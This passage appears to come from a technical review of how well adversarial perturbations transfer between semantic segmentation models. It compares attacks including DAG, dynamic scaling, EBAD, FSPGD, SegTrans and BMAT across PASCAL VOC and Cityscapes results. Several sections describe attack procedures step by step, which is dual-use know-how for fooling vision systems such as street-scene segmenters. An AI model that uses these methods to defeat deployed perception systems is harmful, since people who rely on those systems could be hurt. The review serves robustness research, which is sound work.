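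Adding the two perturbations fooled both of the models they came from. Xie and colleagues suggest that this worked because different architectures produce roughly orthogonal perturbations, which don't interfere with each other. But this gives no reason to expect the sum to fool a third architecture, and the sum had little effect on DeepLab-ResNet-101, which lost 0.66 points to one perturbation, 2.13 to the other and 2.85 to their sum. As in the tests on gaze models, shuffling the perturbation's rows and columns almost eliminated the effect, reducing the loss to 0.07 points.

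Unlike the ensemble attacks on classifiers and saliency models, DAG computes a perturbation for each model separately and then adds them, so the sum is not optimized to exploit weaknesses that the models share.

### Attacks that fail when the image is resized

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) allowed larger perturbations, with an L-infinity bound of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The perturbations were made on a ResNet-101 version of DeepLab v2, then tested on other models and on the same model with the image shrunk to 75% or 50% of its size. Some attacks were untargeted, while others pushed each pixel towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table shows the percentage of each target's clean accuracy that remained, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

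| Target | One step, untargeted | One step, least likely class | Ten steps, untargeted | Ten steps, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, full size (white-box) | 37.7 | 35.1 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Same model, image at 75% | 62.2 | 61.6 | 88.6 | 89.9 |
| Same model, image at 50% | 84.8 | 83.7 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| DeepLab v2 with VGG | 66.9 | 63.8 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| FCN with VGG | 65.8 | 64.7 | 86.0 | 84.9 |

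The ten-step attacks almost stopped working when the image was half its original size, even though the network and its weights were the same. Arnab and colleagues explain that convolutional networks are not scale-invariant. A filter responds to a pattern of a certain width in pixels, and resizing the image changes the pattern's width.

Segmentation models handle scale in different ways. Some process the image at several sizes, and others use dilated convolutions or pool features over regions of several sizes. A perturbation that works at only one scale may therefore fail to transfer to a new architecture for much the same reason that it fails on a resized image.

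In these tests, the number of steps affected transfer much more than the choice of goal, which made almost no difference. As with classifiers, the single-step attack damaged the surrogate less than multi-step attacks did but damaged other models more, probably because it overfits less and uses more of the perturbation budget.

Single-step attacks don't always transfer better, though. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared FGSM with ten-step PGD, using a ResNet-50 DeepLab as the surrogate. FGSM did more damage to a VGG-based FCN (a 29% loss, against 13% for PGD), but PGD did more damage to a ResNet-101 DeepLab (46%, against 34% for FGSM).

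Arnab and colleagues also generated perturbations on a version of DeepLab v2 that processes three image sizes at once. Under the ten-step attack aimed at the least likely class, the half-size version kept 20.0% of its accuracy, down from 96.9%, and the VGG-based FCN kept 78.5%, down from 84.9%. Using several scales greatly improved transfer across image sizes but did much less for transfer between architectures.

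### Copying a chosen picture

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) reported the most pessimistic result in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*. They trained three dilated residual networks with the same architecture but different initial weights. They then used two attacks, DAG and Houdini, to alter street photographs so that one model would output a map in the shape of the cartoon character Hello Kitty. Houdini's loss combines the model's confidence with the accuracy measure for the task.

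Each altered image caused the model it was made for to assign the chosen label to at least 96% of pixels, but the other two models rarely produced the chosen picture. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the perturbation may concentrate on certain regions and that the models use the context around those regions differently, but they did not test this explanation.

The test is very strict because it scores how closely the target's output matches a chosen map, rather than how much accuracy the target loses. The score excludes pixels whose correct label already matches the map. An attack that made the target label every car as road and every road as sky would ruin the output but still fail, because the result would not look like Hello Kitty.

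As a control, Xiao and colleagues trained classifiers with the same architectures and found that targeted attacks transferred well between them, so the architecture alone probably did not prevent transfer. But the classifiers were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contain very small images and have ten classes each. Changing the predicted class of one such image to one of nine wrong classes is far easier than making a segmentation model assign chosen labels to thousands of pixels. The control therefore does not show that untargeted attacks transfer worse between segmentation models than between classifiers.

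### When more steps help and when they hurt

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, questioned the negative results by running an attack for different numbers of steps and testing the altered images on other models. They used the basic iterative method with a bound of 0.03 (just under 8/255) and steps of 0.01, so a colour value could reach its limit in three steps.

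Gu and colleagues first tested attacks on classifiers, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With every surrogate, transfer improved over the first few steps and got worse once the attack had run for more than about 20. The decline was steeper for ResNet surrogates than for VGG ones. Gu and colleagues attribute the steeper decline to ResNet's residual blocks, which add a learned correction to a copy of their input. They argue that a long attack begins to exploit these corrections, which other architectures don't share.

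Segmentation models behaved differently from classifiers, and from one another:

- **FCN with a VGG-16 backbone:** the attack never overfitted. Transfer had not declined even after 10,000 steps.
- **PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone:** transfer began to decline after only about five steps. PSPNet is a segmentation model that pools features over regions of several sizes.
- **PSPNet with ResNet-101 and DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50:** the attack also overfitted quickly.

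An attacker who always takes ten or twenty steps, as is common with classifiers, would therefore stop too early on the VGG model and too late on the ResNet models.

Gu and colleagues suspect that attacks on ResNet-based segmentation models overfit so fast because the loss averages over all the pixels. They think this gives a gradient that fits the surrogate more accurately than a classifier's single loss does. But the VGG-based FCN's loss also averages over pixels, and the attack on that model didn't overfit at all. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, and its effect may vary between models.

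It is also uncertain whether the backbone causes the difference. The VGG surrogate was an FCN, and all the ResNet surrogates were PSPNet or DeepLabV3, so the backbone and the rest of the design changed together. VGG and ResNet classifiers show a similar but milder contrast, which supports the backbone explanation, but an FCN with a ResNet backbone would have been a more direct test.

He and colleagues also found that a VGG-based FCN was a good surrogate. A ResNet-101 DeepLab lost 62% of its accuracy under ten-step PGD attacks made on the FCN, but 46% under those made on a ResNet-50 DeepLab. The FCN's perturbations were larger, though both attacks had the same L-infinity bound, possibly because its gradients changed sign less often. Size doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the two surrogates gave perturbations of equal size with FGSM and the FCN still did more damage (40% against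 34%).

### Dynamic scaling

Even without overfitting, the attacks made on the VGG-based FCN left other models with a good part of their accuracy. Gu and colleagues attribute this to differences in how models handle scale. Their remedy, dynamic scaling, changes the size of the image throughout the attack. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw a random ratio between 0.5 and 1.5.
2. Resize the current image and the correct label map by that ratio.
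3. Compute the average cross-entropy on the resized pair, and trace its gradient back through the resizing to the full-size image.
4. Take an ordinary step on the full-size image and keep the result within the budget.

An attacker who resizes the image has to resize the segmentation labels too, because resizing moves each object's pixels and the old label map would no longer match them. Attacks on classifiers already used random resizing by then, but they didn't have to change the label, since a picture of a dog is labeled "dog" at any size.

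The table shows the target's mIoU on PASCAL VOC. The first number in each pair is after an attack at a fixed scale, and the second is after 1,000 steps with dynamic scaling.

| Attack made on | FCN8s-VGG16 | PSPNet-Res50 | DeepLabV3-Res50 | PSPNet-Res101 | DeepLabV3-Res101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 69.10 | 78.55 | 78.17 | 79.11 | 80.55 |
| FCN8s-VGG16 | 0.69 → 0.41 | 29.79 → 12.21 | 31.95 → 9.69 | 40.32 → 20.38 | 41.19 → 23.70 |
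| PSPNet-Res50 | 44.17 → 19.95 | 5.09 → 2.07 | 6.57 → 2.56 | 37.06 → 16.10 | 38.98 → 18.57 |
| DeepLabV3-Res50 | 26.19 → 19.63 | 3.63 → 2.31 | 3.14 → 2.15 | 22.01 → 12.32 | 22.58 → 13.64 |

With FCN8s-VGG16 as the surrogate, the fixed-scale attack lowered the mIoU of DeepLabV3-Res50 from 78.17 to 31.95, and dynamic scaling lowered it to 9.69. Both attacks ran for 1,000 steps, so the larger drop comes from dynamic scaling. On Cityscapes, with the same surrogate and target, mIoU fell from 63.5 on clean images to 21.83 with the fixed-scale attack and 3.83 with dynamic scaling.

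For the ResNet surrogates, the fixed-scale results are from step 5, where transfer was best, and the dynamic-scaling results are from step 1,000. The improvement on these surrogates therefore reflects both the resizing and the extra steps it makes possible. With dynamic scaling, Gu and colleagues saw no overfitting on any surrogate, even after 10,000 steps. This helps attackers who can't test the target, because they don't know when to stop a fixed-scale attack.

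Dynamic scaling also kept perturbations effective after resizing. In attacks on PSPNet-Res50, the model scored 56.11 on the image resized to 75% when the attack used a fixed scale, compared with 2.91 when it used dynamic scaling. Varying the size by 10% in either direction greatly improved transfer from PSPNet to FCN8s, and the benefit levelled off at 50%.

The method seems to need many steps to reach its full effect. Gu and colleagues report good transfer after 200 steps. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared PGD with D-Scaling, which appears to be the same method, using ten steps by default. On average across nine combinations of models and datasets, PGD lowered mIoU by 27 points and D-Scaling by 36, a gain of 9 points. In the table above, resizing added 17 to 22 points to the damage done by the FCN8s surrogate. (The *SegTrans* averages exclude three other combinations,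 whose results repeat the figures for another attack, probably by mistake.)

Researchers have also proposed explanations other than scale. Song and colleagues emphasise how models use the context around an object, and Park and colleagues focus on the similarity of intermediate features.

### Models that share a backbone

In Gu and colleagues' experiments, attacks transferred much better when the surrogate had exactly the same backbone as the target. At a fixed scale, the attack on PSPNet-Res50 reduced DeepLabV3-Res50 to 8% of its accuracy, but reduced DeepLabV3-Res101 only to 48% and the VGG-based FCN only to 64%. Perturbations made on DeepLabV3-Res50 even did slightly more damage to PSPNet-Res50 than perturbations made on PSPNet-Res50 itself.

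ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 belong to the same family, but the attack on PSPNet-Res50 transferred much less well to the deeper version. Transfer may depend on the pretrained weights rather than the general design. That would also fit the Hello Kitty experiment, in which the three models had identical architectures but different initial weights. None of these studies tested weights and design separately.

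Arnab and colleagues found a much weaker advantage from sharing a backbone. After their ten-step attack on DeepLab v2 with ResNet-101, an FCN with the same backbone kept 80.3% of its accuracy, while the VGG version kept 84.9%. A shared backbone evidently does not guarantee transfer when the attack has overfitted to its surrogate.

Dynamic scaling narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With PSPNet-Res50 as the surrogate, it left DeepLabV3-Res50 with 3% of its accuracy, DeepLabV3-Res101 with 23% and the FCN with 29%.

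More recent models show a similar pattern. *SwitchPatch* (2025) tested visible patches, which cover part of the scene instead of faintly changing it. The patches succeeded in 47–60% of cases when transferred between two transformer-based segmentation models, SegFormer and SETR, but in only 19–39% when transferred between either of these and the convolutional DeepLabV3.

### How far the findings conflict

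Several of the studies used PASCAL VOC images and attacked a ResNet-101 DeepLab with perturbations made on a VGG-based FCN. Their versions of the models differ somewhat but are similar enough for a rough comparison. He et al. report perturbation size as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a score in decibels that rises as the average squared change falls. The table converts this to a typical change per colour value.

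| Study | Attack | Steps | Typical change (0–255 scale) | Clean accuracy remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | DAG | about 54 | 0.4 | 97% |
| He and colleagues | DAG | 10 | 1.9 | 71% |
| He and colleagues | PGD | 10 | 3.7 | 38% |
| Gu and colleagues | Fixed scale | 1,000 | not reported (limit 7.7) | 51% |
| Gu and colleagues | Dynamic scaling | 1,000 | not reported (limit 7.7) | 29% |

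In the first three rows, the damage rises with perturbation size. The near-total failure of DAG to transfer in 2017 is therefore weak evidence about whether segmentation models share weaknesses, because its perturbations were far too faint to exploit them. Similarly, on salient object detectors, a DAG attack with tiny perturbations barely transferred, while a PGD attack with much larger ones transferred well. He and colleagues note that DAG altered images less than the other attacks they tested, but changing the attack also changes the loss, so size may not explain the whole difference.

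Arnab and colleagues used about the same perturbation bound as Gu's group, so faint perturbations can't explain the Arnab group's results. In 2023, He and colleagues obtained a similar result under similar conditions, using ten-step PGD on ResNet-based DeepLab models. The VGG-based FCN kept 87% of its accuracy, close to the 86% in Arnab's study. Gu's group got better transfer from similar surrogates by stopping after five larger steps, which left their FCN with 38% or 64% of its accuracy, depending on the surrogate. Adding dynamic scaling lowered both figures to less than 30%.

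The effect of running the attack for longer is clearest in tests on resized images, where Arnab's and Gu's groups both attacked a VGG-based FCN at a fixed scale. After ten steps, Arnab's model kept 75% of its accuracy when the image was shrunk to 75% of its size. After 1,000 steps, Gu's model had an mIoU of 10.67 at that size, about 16% of what Arnab's FCN scored there on clean images. The two groups trained their own models and used different step sizes, but small differences in training are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

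The Hello Kitty result is the only one that these later experiments do not address. Gu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so their success shows that a perturbation can ruin the output of an unseen segmentation model, but not that an attacker can choose what the model outputs instead.

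## Which methods transfer best between segmentation models?

No study has run all the leading attacks on the same segmentation models, but several attacks have worked well in separate tests. The best leave an unseen convolutional model with about a fifth of its accuracy under the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They work by disturbing the surrogate's intermediate features, showing it only pieces of the image, or resizing the image and its labels together. Giving some pixels more weight in the loss helps much less. Transformers are usually harder to fool than convolutional models, although an attack from 2026 does well against one transformer.

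### Ensembles with balanced losses

*Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) attacks object detectors and segmentation models using several surrogates at once. Its method, EBAD, uses a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses. The weights matter because object detectors use different loss functions. In targeted attacks, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times Faster R-CNN's, so an unweighted sum would mostly reflect YOLOv3.

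With N surrogates whose losses are L₁ to L_N, EBAD gives surrogate i the weight

αᵢ = (L₁ + … + L_N) / (N · Lᵢ)

For two surrogates with losses of 60 and 1, the weights are 61 / (2 × 60) ≈ 0.51 and 61 / (2 × 1) = 30.5. Multiplying each loss by its weight gives 30.5 for both. The total is still 61, but each model now contributes half of it, whereas without the weights they would contribute 98% and 2%. The formula balances the losses but not their gradients, so a model with an unusually steep loss can still dominate the attack.

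Balancing made a large difference for detectors. With perturbations limited to 10/255, balancing raised the success rate on Faster R-CNN from 28% to 71% but lowered it slightly on YOLOv3, from 92% to 86%. Success rates on five unseen detectors rose from 6–13% to 12–36%.

The segmentation models in the study all use cross-entropy loss, so their losses are already similar in size. Cai and colleagues note that balancing the losses therefore matters less for these models. EBAD's segmentation results come mostly from using more surrogates and, in the stronger version of the attack, from querying the target.

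The query-free version computes the balanced weights and uses them to make the adversarial image. The query-based version also tests that image on the target, then raises or lowers one surrogate's weight, makes a new image and tests again. It keeps whichever weight does the most damage and moves on to the next surrogate, using up to 20 queries in total. That is far fewer than most query-based attacks need, but the method is no longer a pure transfer attack because it relies on feedback from the target.

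The table shows the mIoU of four target models on Cityscapes. The FCN and the ensembles all use ResNet-50 backbones.

| Surrogates | Queries | PSPNet-Res50 | PSPNet-Res101 | DeepLabV3-Res50 | DeepLabV3-Res101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 77.92 | 78.28 | 79.12 | 77.12 |
| PSPNet-Res50 | 0 | 3.43 (white-box) | 24.18 | 5.05 | 25.74 |
| FCN | 0 | 2.68 | 6.92 | 5.16 | 10.13 |
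| FCN and UPerNet | 0 | 5.07 | 8.32 | 5.19 | 8.74 |
| Six models | 0 | 3.62 | 4.91 | 4.02 | 4.84 |
| Six models | 20 | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.94 | 1.09 |

Much of the big improvement that Cai and colleagues appear to get from a two-model ensemble comes from choosing a better surrogate. Their main comparison uses PSPNet or DeepLabV3 as the single surrogate, but an attack generated on the FCN alone, reported in their supplementary material, does about as well as the two-model ensemble. Going from one model to six does help against the ResNet-101 targets.

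On PASCAL VOC, the benefit of extra surrogates is clearer. The mIoU of DeepLabV3-Res101 fell to 38.66 with one surrogate, 24.63 with six, and 17.61 with six surrogates and 20 queries. But dynamic scaling, which resizes the image and labels at every step, had reduced the same type of model to 13.64 with one surrogate and no queries.

Matching the surrogate's backbone to the target's helped about as much as adding five surrogates. In tests by Cai and colleagues, one ResNet-101 surrogate reduced PSPNet-Res101's score to 24.76, while six ResNet-50 surrogates reduced it to 24.28. Six ResNet-101 surrogates reduced it to 12.49.

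EBAD also provides some evidence that an attacker can choose what an unseen segmentation model outputs. Cai and colleagues took the class covering the largest area of each street scene, often road, and tried to make the target give that whole region one unlikely label. These are the percentages of pixels in the region that received the chosen label:

| Surrogates | Queries | PSPNet-Res50 | DeepLabV3-Res101 |
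|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 39% | 8% |
| 5 | 0 | 52% | 16% |
| 5 | 20 | 93% | 70% |

Most of the control came from the queries. Without them, transfer relabelled about half the region when the target had the same backbone as the surrogates, and much less otherwise. The task is also easier than drawing Hello Kitty because it only requires assigning one label to an existing region.

### Weighting the pixels

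In an ordinary attack, pixels that the surrogate already mislabels can have large gradients and dominate the loss while other pixels are still labelled correctly. SegPGD (2022) gives more weight to the pixels that are still correct.

Jia, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *TranSegPGD*, added a second stage intended to improve transfer. For each pixel, the attack computes the KL divergence between the surrogate's class probabilities on the adversarial image and those on the clean image. Pixels whose divergence is above average form a group H, and the rest form a group R. The loss is then

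L = [(1 − β) · Σ_H ℓᵤ + β · Σ_R ℓᵤ] / N

where ℓᵤ is the cross-entropy at pixel u, N is the number of pixels and β is small enough to favour H. If three pixels have divergences of 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4, the average is 1.0 and only the third pixel gets the higher weight. The attack therefore concentrates on the pixels whose predictions have already changed the most, whereas DAG drops a pixel as soon as the surrogate gets it wrong.

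The reasoning comes from work on classifiers, where adversarial images further from normal data seem to transfer better. Jia and colleagues assume the same holds for individual pixels.

TranSegPGD improved only slightly on PGD. On PASCAL VOC, with 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255, it lowered mIoU by 1.3 to 3.3 points more than PGD when the surrogate and target had different ResNet backbones. With PSPNet-Res50 as the surrogate, PGD lowered PSPNet-Res101's mIoU to 36.91 and TranSegPGD lowered it to 34.57. Momentum alone was more effective, lowering it to 29.71, and combining momentum with pixel weighting lowered it to 26.42.

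Song and colleagues later tested TranSegPGD on other combinations of models and found a similar average gain of about 2.6 points over PGD. The method seems to give a real but small improvement, and an attacker can combine it with other techniques.

In separate tests, the second stage contributed somewhat more to transfer than the first. The first stage alone reduced the surrogate's mIoU from 4.60 to 2.80 but lowered that of the target, DeepLabV3-Res101, by only 0.56 points. The second stage alone reduced the surrogate's mIoU only to 3.93 but lowered the target's by 1.37 points.

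### Why success on the surrogate is a poor guide

Some attacks on segmentation models, such as CosPGD and RP-PGD, are designed mainly to do as much damage as possible to the surrogate, the model they are made on. CosPGD weights each pixel by how closely the prediction matches the correct label, and RP-PGD uses information about image regions and the typical features of each class. Park and colleagues compared both with other attacks on PASCAL VOC images, using PSPNet-Res50 as the surrogate. Every attack ran for 20 steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

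| Attack | PSPNet-Res50 (surrogate) | DeepLabV3-Res101 | FCN-VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 80.22 | 82.88 | 59.80 |
| PGD | 7.72 | 59.41 | 45.70 |
| SegPGD | 5.41 | 58.95 | 45.43 |
| CosPGD | 1.84 | 64.37 | 45.99 |
| RP-PGD | 0.38 | 69.96 | 46.85 |
| NI-FGSM | 7.71 | 38.52 | 32.94 |
| DI-FGSM | 6.41 | 35.25 | 37.34 |

RP-PGD almost completely destroys the surrogate's output, but the target DeepLabV3-Res101 keeps 84% of its accuracy. PGD does less damage to the surrogate but more to both targets. The two attacks that transfer best in the table, NI-FGSM and DI-FGSM, were designed for classifiers. NI-FGSM adds a look-ahead form of momentum, and DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image.

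Overfitting is a likely reason. Once the surrogate is wrong at almost every pixel, the attack can improve its score only by changing the surrogate's predictions for the few remaining pixels, which may require perturbations that work on that model alone.

However, attacks that do well on the surrogate can also transfer well. In tests by Song and colleagues, CosPGD transferred better than PGD in 10 of 12 comparisons, by about 3 points on average. Their attacks ran for 10 steps instead of 20, so CosPGD may have had less time to overfit. An attacker still can't tell which method will transfer best by checking which one damages the surrogate most.

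White-box success rates can be much higher than transfer success rates. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, PGD had an average success rate of 88% on the models used to make the perturbations and 4.4% on other models.

### Disturbing the surrogate's features

Park and colleagues argue that attacks on a segmentation model's final output fail to account for how similar the model's internal features are for separate objects of the same class. Two cars at opposite ends of a street, for example, produce almost the same features in the middle layers, so an ordinary attack tends to change both in similar ways. They think this makes the perturbation less varied and less likely to fool another model.

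Their attack, FSPGD, works on the features at one intermediate layer. Let fₓ(i) be the surrogate's feature vector at location i for the clean image, and fₐ(i) the vector for the adversarial image. The attack measures similarity with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and combines two losses:

- **External loss:** L_ex = −(1/N) Σᵢ cos(fₓ(i), fₐ(i)). This rises as each location's features move away from their clean values.
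- **Internal loss:** L_in = −(1/2K) Σ cos(fₐ(p), fₐ(q)), summed over K pairs of locations p and q whose clean features have a cosine above 0.5. This rises as similar objects become less alike.

Suppose two car locations have the clean features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8. If the attack rotates both by a right angle, to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), each vector's cosine with its clean version falls from 1 to 0, which improves the external loss. But the cosine between the two vectors is still 0.8, so the internal loss doesn't change. To improve both losses, the attack has to move the two cars' features in different directions.

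At step t of T, counting from zero, FSPGD maximises

L = λₜ · L_ex + (1 − λₜ) · L_in, where λₜ = t/T

With 20 steps, the attack starts with only the internal loss, gives the two losses equal weight halfway through, and ends with 95% of the weight on the external loss. Neither loss uses the correct labels, so the attacker doesn't need annotated images.

The external loss worked well alone, but the internal loss did not, and mixing them equally throughout was no better than using the external loss alone. Only a schedule that shifted gradually from the internal to the external loss gave a clear improvement. Park and colleagues think that making the features more varied early on gives the external loss a better starting point.

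Attacks on middle layers transferred best for both convolutional and transformer surrogates. Park and colleagues explain that early layers mainly capture textures, while late layers are too specific to the surrogate. Earlier work on gaze models favoured deeper layers, but it measured success on the same models used to make the perturbations. The best layer for damaging a surrogate may be too deep for good transfer.

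Under the conditions in the table above, FSPGD reduced the score of DeepLabV3-Res101 from 82.88 to 16.84 and that of FCN-VGG16 from 59.80 to 19.75. The best competing attack left them at 35.25 and 32.94. On the surrogate, FSPGD left a score of 3.39 and was less effective than CosPGD or RP-PGD.

### Attacking parts of the image

Segmentation models use context, so if a perturbation disguises a motorcycle, a model may still recognise it from the person sitting on it. Song and colleagues designed SegTrans, published in October 2025, to stop the surrogate from using context to correct its output.

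SegTrans divides the image into a grid of 16 cells. In each cell, it keeps one randomly placed rectangle and turns everything else black. At every step, it makes five such partial images, computes the loss on each, and uses the gradients to update a single perturbation for the whole image. Because the rectangles change, the attack eventually covers most of the scene without relying on the connections between parts of the scene.

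Song and colleagues tested the role of context by removing the background from the test images, and attacks then did more damage. This supports their explanation, but SegTrans may also work for a simpler reason. The changing rectangles, like random resizing, force the perturbation to work on many versions of an image, which could reduce overfitting even if context played no part.

SegTrans did better than EBAD in all 12 comparisons, lowering mIoU by about 3 to 17 points more (8.55 on average), although it also altered the images more. On average, PGD lowered mIoU by 30 points, momentum by 42, EBAD by 43 and SegTrans by 52. It is hard to know why EBAD barely beat momentum here, because the comparison lists each EBAD result under a single surrogate rather than the ensemble that produced it.

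Song and colleagues also tested every combination of 12 surrogates and 12 targets on two datasets, using "success rate" to mean the number of mIoU points lost. SegTrans averaged about 50.3 across these 288 settings, or 49.4 without the 24 in which the surrogate and target are the same model. They state that it achieved a success rate of over 50% across the 288 settings, but this is true only of the overall average, as 128 of the individual results are below 50.

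A fixed threshold of 50 points isn't very meaningful. A MobileNet version of FCN scored only 52.98 on clean images, so an attack that cut its score by 42 points removed most of its accuracy but still fell short of the threshold.

The backbone has a strong effect in Song and colleagues' results, although they conclude that the choice of surrogate matters little. The table gives the mIoU of three versions of PSPNet on PASCAL VOC images after attacks generated using three versions of FCN.

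| FCN surrogate's backbone | PSPNet-MobileNet | PSPNet-Res50 | PSPNet-Res101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 66.60 | 71.54 | 77.97 |
| MobileNet | 0.87 | 28.40 | 42.60 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.40 | 1.68 | 13.90 |
| ResNet-101 | 19.28 | 8.99 | 1.05 |

The attack removes almost all of the target model's accuracy when the source and target share a backbone, even though FCN and PSPNet are different designs. With different backbones, the target keeps between 13% and 55% of its accuracy.

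### Comparing the methods on similar models

Each of these studies attacked a ResNet-101 DeepLab using PASCAL VOC images and one or more surrogates with ResNet-50 backbones. All limited perturbations to about 8/255, so their results are roughly comparable.

| Attack | Clean mIoU | After a plain attack in the same study | After this attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TranSegPGD | 80.55 | 38.59 | 36.74 | 46% |
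| EBAD, six surrogates, no queries | 78.70 | 38.66 | 24.63 | 31% |
| Dynamic scaling | 80.55 | 38.98 | 18.57 | 23% |
| SegTrans | 75.62 | 36.60 | 17.53 | 23% |
| FSPGD | 82.88 | 59.41 | 16.84 | 20% |

The top three methods are too close to rank. Their step counts ranged from 10 to 1,000, and SegTrans was tested on DeepLabV3+, a later design than the other targets. The safer conclusion is that all three transfer much better than plain PGD, while TranSegPGD transfers only slightly better than PGD.

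The plain attacks' results also depend heavily on the particular models. Two studies ran PGD from PSPNet-Res50 to DeepLabV3-Res101 with the same perturbation limit, step size and number of steps. The target kept 48% of its accuracy in Jia and colleagues' study and 72% in Park and colleagues'. Park and colleagues' models apparently share fewer weaknesses, which makes FSPGD's result more impressive. But the gap between the two PGD results is larger than the gaps between most of the attacks in the table.

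FSPGD, SegTrans and dynamic scaling change different parts of the attack, so an attacker could probably combine them. For example, FSPGD could compute its feature losses on randomly resized images. None of the three studies tested such a combination.

### Transforming the labels with the image

At each step, attacks on classifiers often shuffle, rotate or resize several copies of the image and average their gradients. In *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, Liang and Pun (2026) found that these methods work badly on segmentation models when the labels are not moved to match the transformed image.

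If an attack swaps the two halves of an image but not the labels, for example, a correct prediction counts as an error, and the attack wastes computation pushing predictions away from labels that were already wrong for those pixels.

Dynamic scaling already avoided this problem for resizing, and Liang and Pun extended the same solution to rotation, shuffled blocks and other transformations. Their surrogate was a ResNet-50 version of DeepLabV3, and they attacked Cityscapes images in 10 steps with a slightly larger limit of 10/255. The table shows the average mIoU of nine models, including the surrogate. The average on clean images was 66.20.

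| Attack | Labels unchanged | Labels moved with the image |
|---|---|---|
| DEM (mild transformations) | 8.25 | 6.59 |
| SIA (a mixture of transformations) | 14.20 | 6.61 |
| BSR (shuffled and rotated blocks) | 39.96 | 10.14 |
| I-C (noise, shuffled blocks and resizing) | 30.29 | 14.06 |

Moving the labels matters most for attacks that heavily rearrange the image. SegPGD and CosPGD, which don't transform the image, left averages of 31.73 and 33.40, although they damaged the surrogate more than any of the four attacks in the table did.

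The ranking also differs from the one for classifiers, where I-C is usually the strongest of the four. Liang and Pun found a similar reversal in models that outline polyps in medical images but did not determine why. The reason may be that shuffling small blocks removes context that a segmentation model needs, so the gradients come from predictions that are already poor. However, SegTrans also removes context and transfers well.

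### Learning where to start

PGD starts from random noise. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, proposed learning a better starting point for each image. Their attack, BMAT, works as follows:

1. Add the current starting perturbation to the image.
2. For several steps, change the perturbation to raise the surrogate's loss, while slightly adjusting the surrogate's weights to lower it.
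3. Try the resulting image on a helper model, and change the starting perturbation to raise the helper's loss.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a few times, then run an ordinary attack from the learned start.

Step 2 changes the surrogate's weights during the attack, so a perturbation that exploits a fragile detail of the surrogate will stop working. The attack therefore has to produce a more general perturbation.

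On Cityscapes, with a ResNet-50 version of DeepLabV3 as the surrogate, PGD lowered DeepLabV3-Res101's score from 80.20 to 15.02, momentum lowered it to 9.55, and BMAT lowered it to 4.54. BMAT was again weaker than PGD on the surrogate itself, where it left a score of 1.34 and PGD left 0.81.

BMAT used a second convolutional model, GCNet, as a helper, whereas PGD and momentum used only the surrogate. The extra model alone doesn't explain BMAT's lead, because Liu, Guo and Gao also gave it to EBAD, whose result was 15.45, no better than PGD's. On image classifiers, BMAT also improved transfer when the helper was a modified copy of the surrogate.

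Most of the benefit came from the learned starting point. Without the changes to the surrogate's weights, BMAT lowered DeepLabV3-Res101's score further, to 3.96. The weight changes helped a little against transformers, lowering SegFormer's score from 29.78 to 28.53.

### Between convolutional models and transformers

The strongest results so far come from attacks between convolutional models, often with related ResNet backbones. When Park and colleagues used FSPGD on PSPNet-Res50 with Cityscapes images, the accuracy of DeepLabV3-Res101 fell from 67.16 to 3.29, but the accuracy of SegFormer, a transformer, fell only from 60.58 to 41.30.

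The next table shows transfers in both directions on Cityscapes from three studies. The baseline is PGD in the first two studies and SegPGD in the third. The last column is for FSPGD in the first study, BMAT in the second and SIA with moved labels in the third.

| Study | Surrogate | Target | Clean | Baseline | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | PSPNet-Res50 | SegFormer | 60.58 | 48.92 | 41.30 |
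| | PSPNet-Res50 | Mask2Former | 68.24 | 59.66 | 47.30 |
| | SegFormer | DeepLabV3-Res101 | 67.16 | 38.25 | 22.06 |
| | SegFormer | Mask2Former | 68.24 | 48.43 | 39.92 |
| Liu, Guo and Gao | FCN | SegFormer | 76.54 | 33.96 | 26.58 |
| | FCN | SETR | 78.10 | 42.09 | 38.35 |
| | SegFormer | DeepLabV3-Res101 | 80.20 | 35.22 | 14.10 |
| | SegFormer | SETR | 78.10 | 43.16 | 37.52 |
| Liang and Pun | DeepLabV3-Res50 | SegFormer | 71.94 | 51.46 | 8.34 |
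| | DeepLabV3-Res50 | DPT | 62.98 | 53.79 | 23.33 |
| | SegFormer | DeepLabV3-Res50 | 68.42 | 42.01 | 9.27 |
| | SegFormer | DPT | 62.98 | 48.22 | 24.14 |

In the first two studies, attacks from a transformer to a convolutional model did more damage than in the opposite direction. With FSPGD, for instance, perturbations generated on SegFormer left DeepLabV3-Res101 with 33% of its accuracy.

Transformers also resisted attacks made on other transformers, so the difference between transformers and convolutional networks is probably not the whole explanation. Perturbations made on SegFormer left Mask2Former with 58% of its accuracy. SETR kept 48% after an attack made on SegFormer and 49% after one made on a convolutional FCN, so using a surrogate from the same family gave the attacker almost no advantage. These results suggest that transformers are harder targets in general, or at least that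 they differ from one another as much as they differ from convolutional networks.

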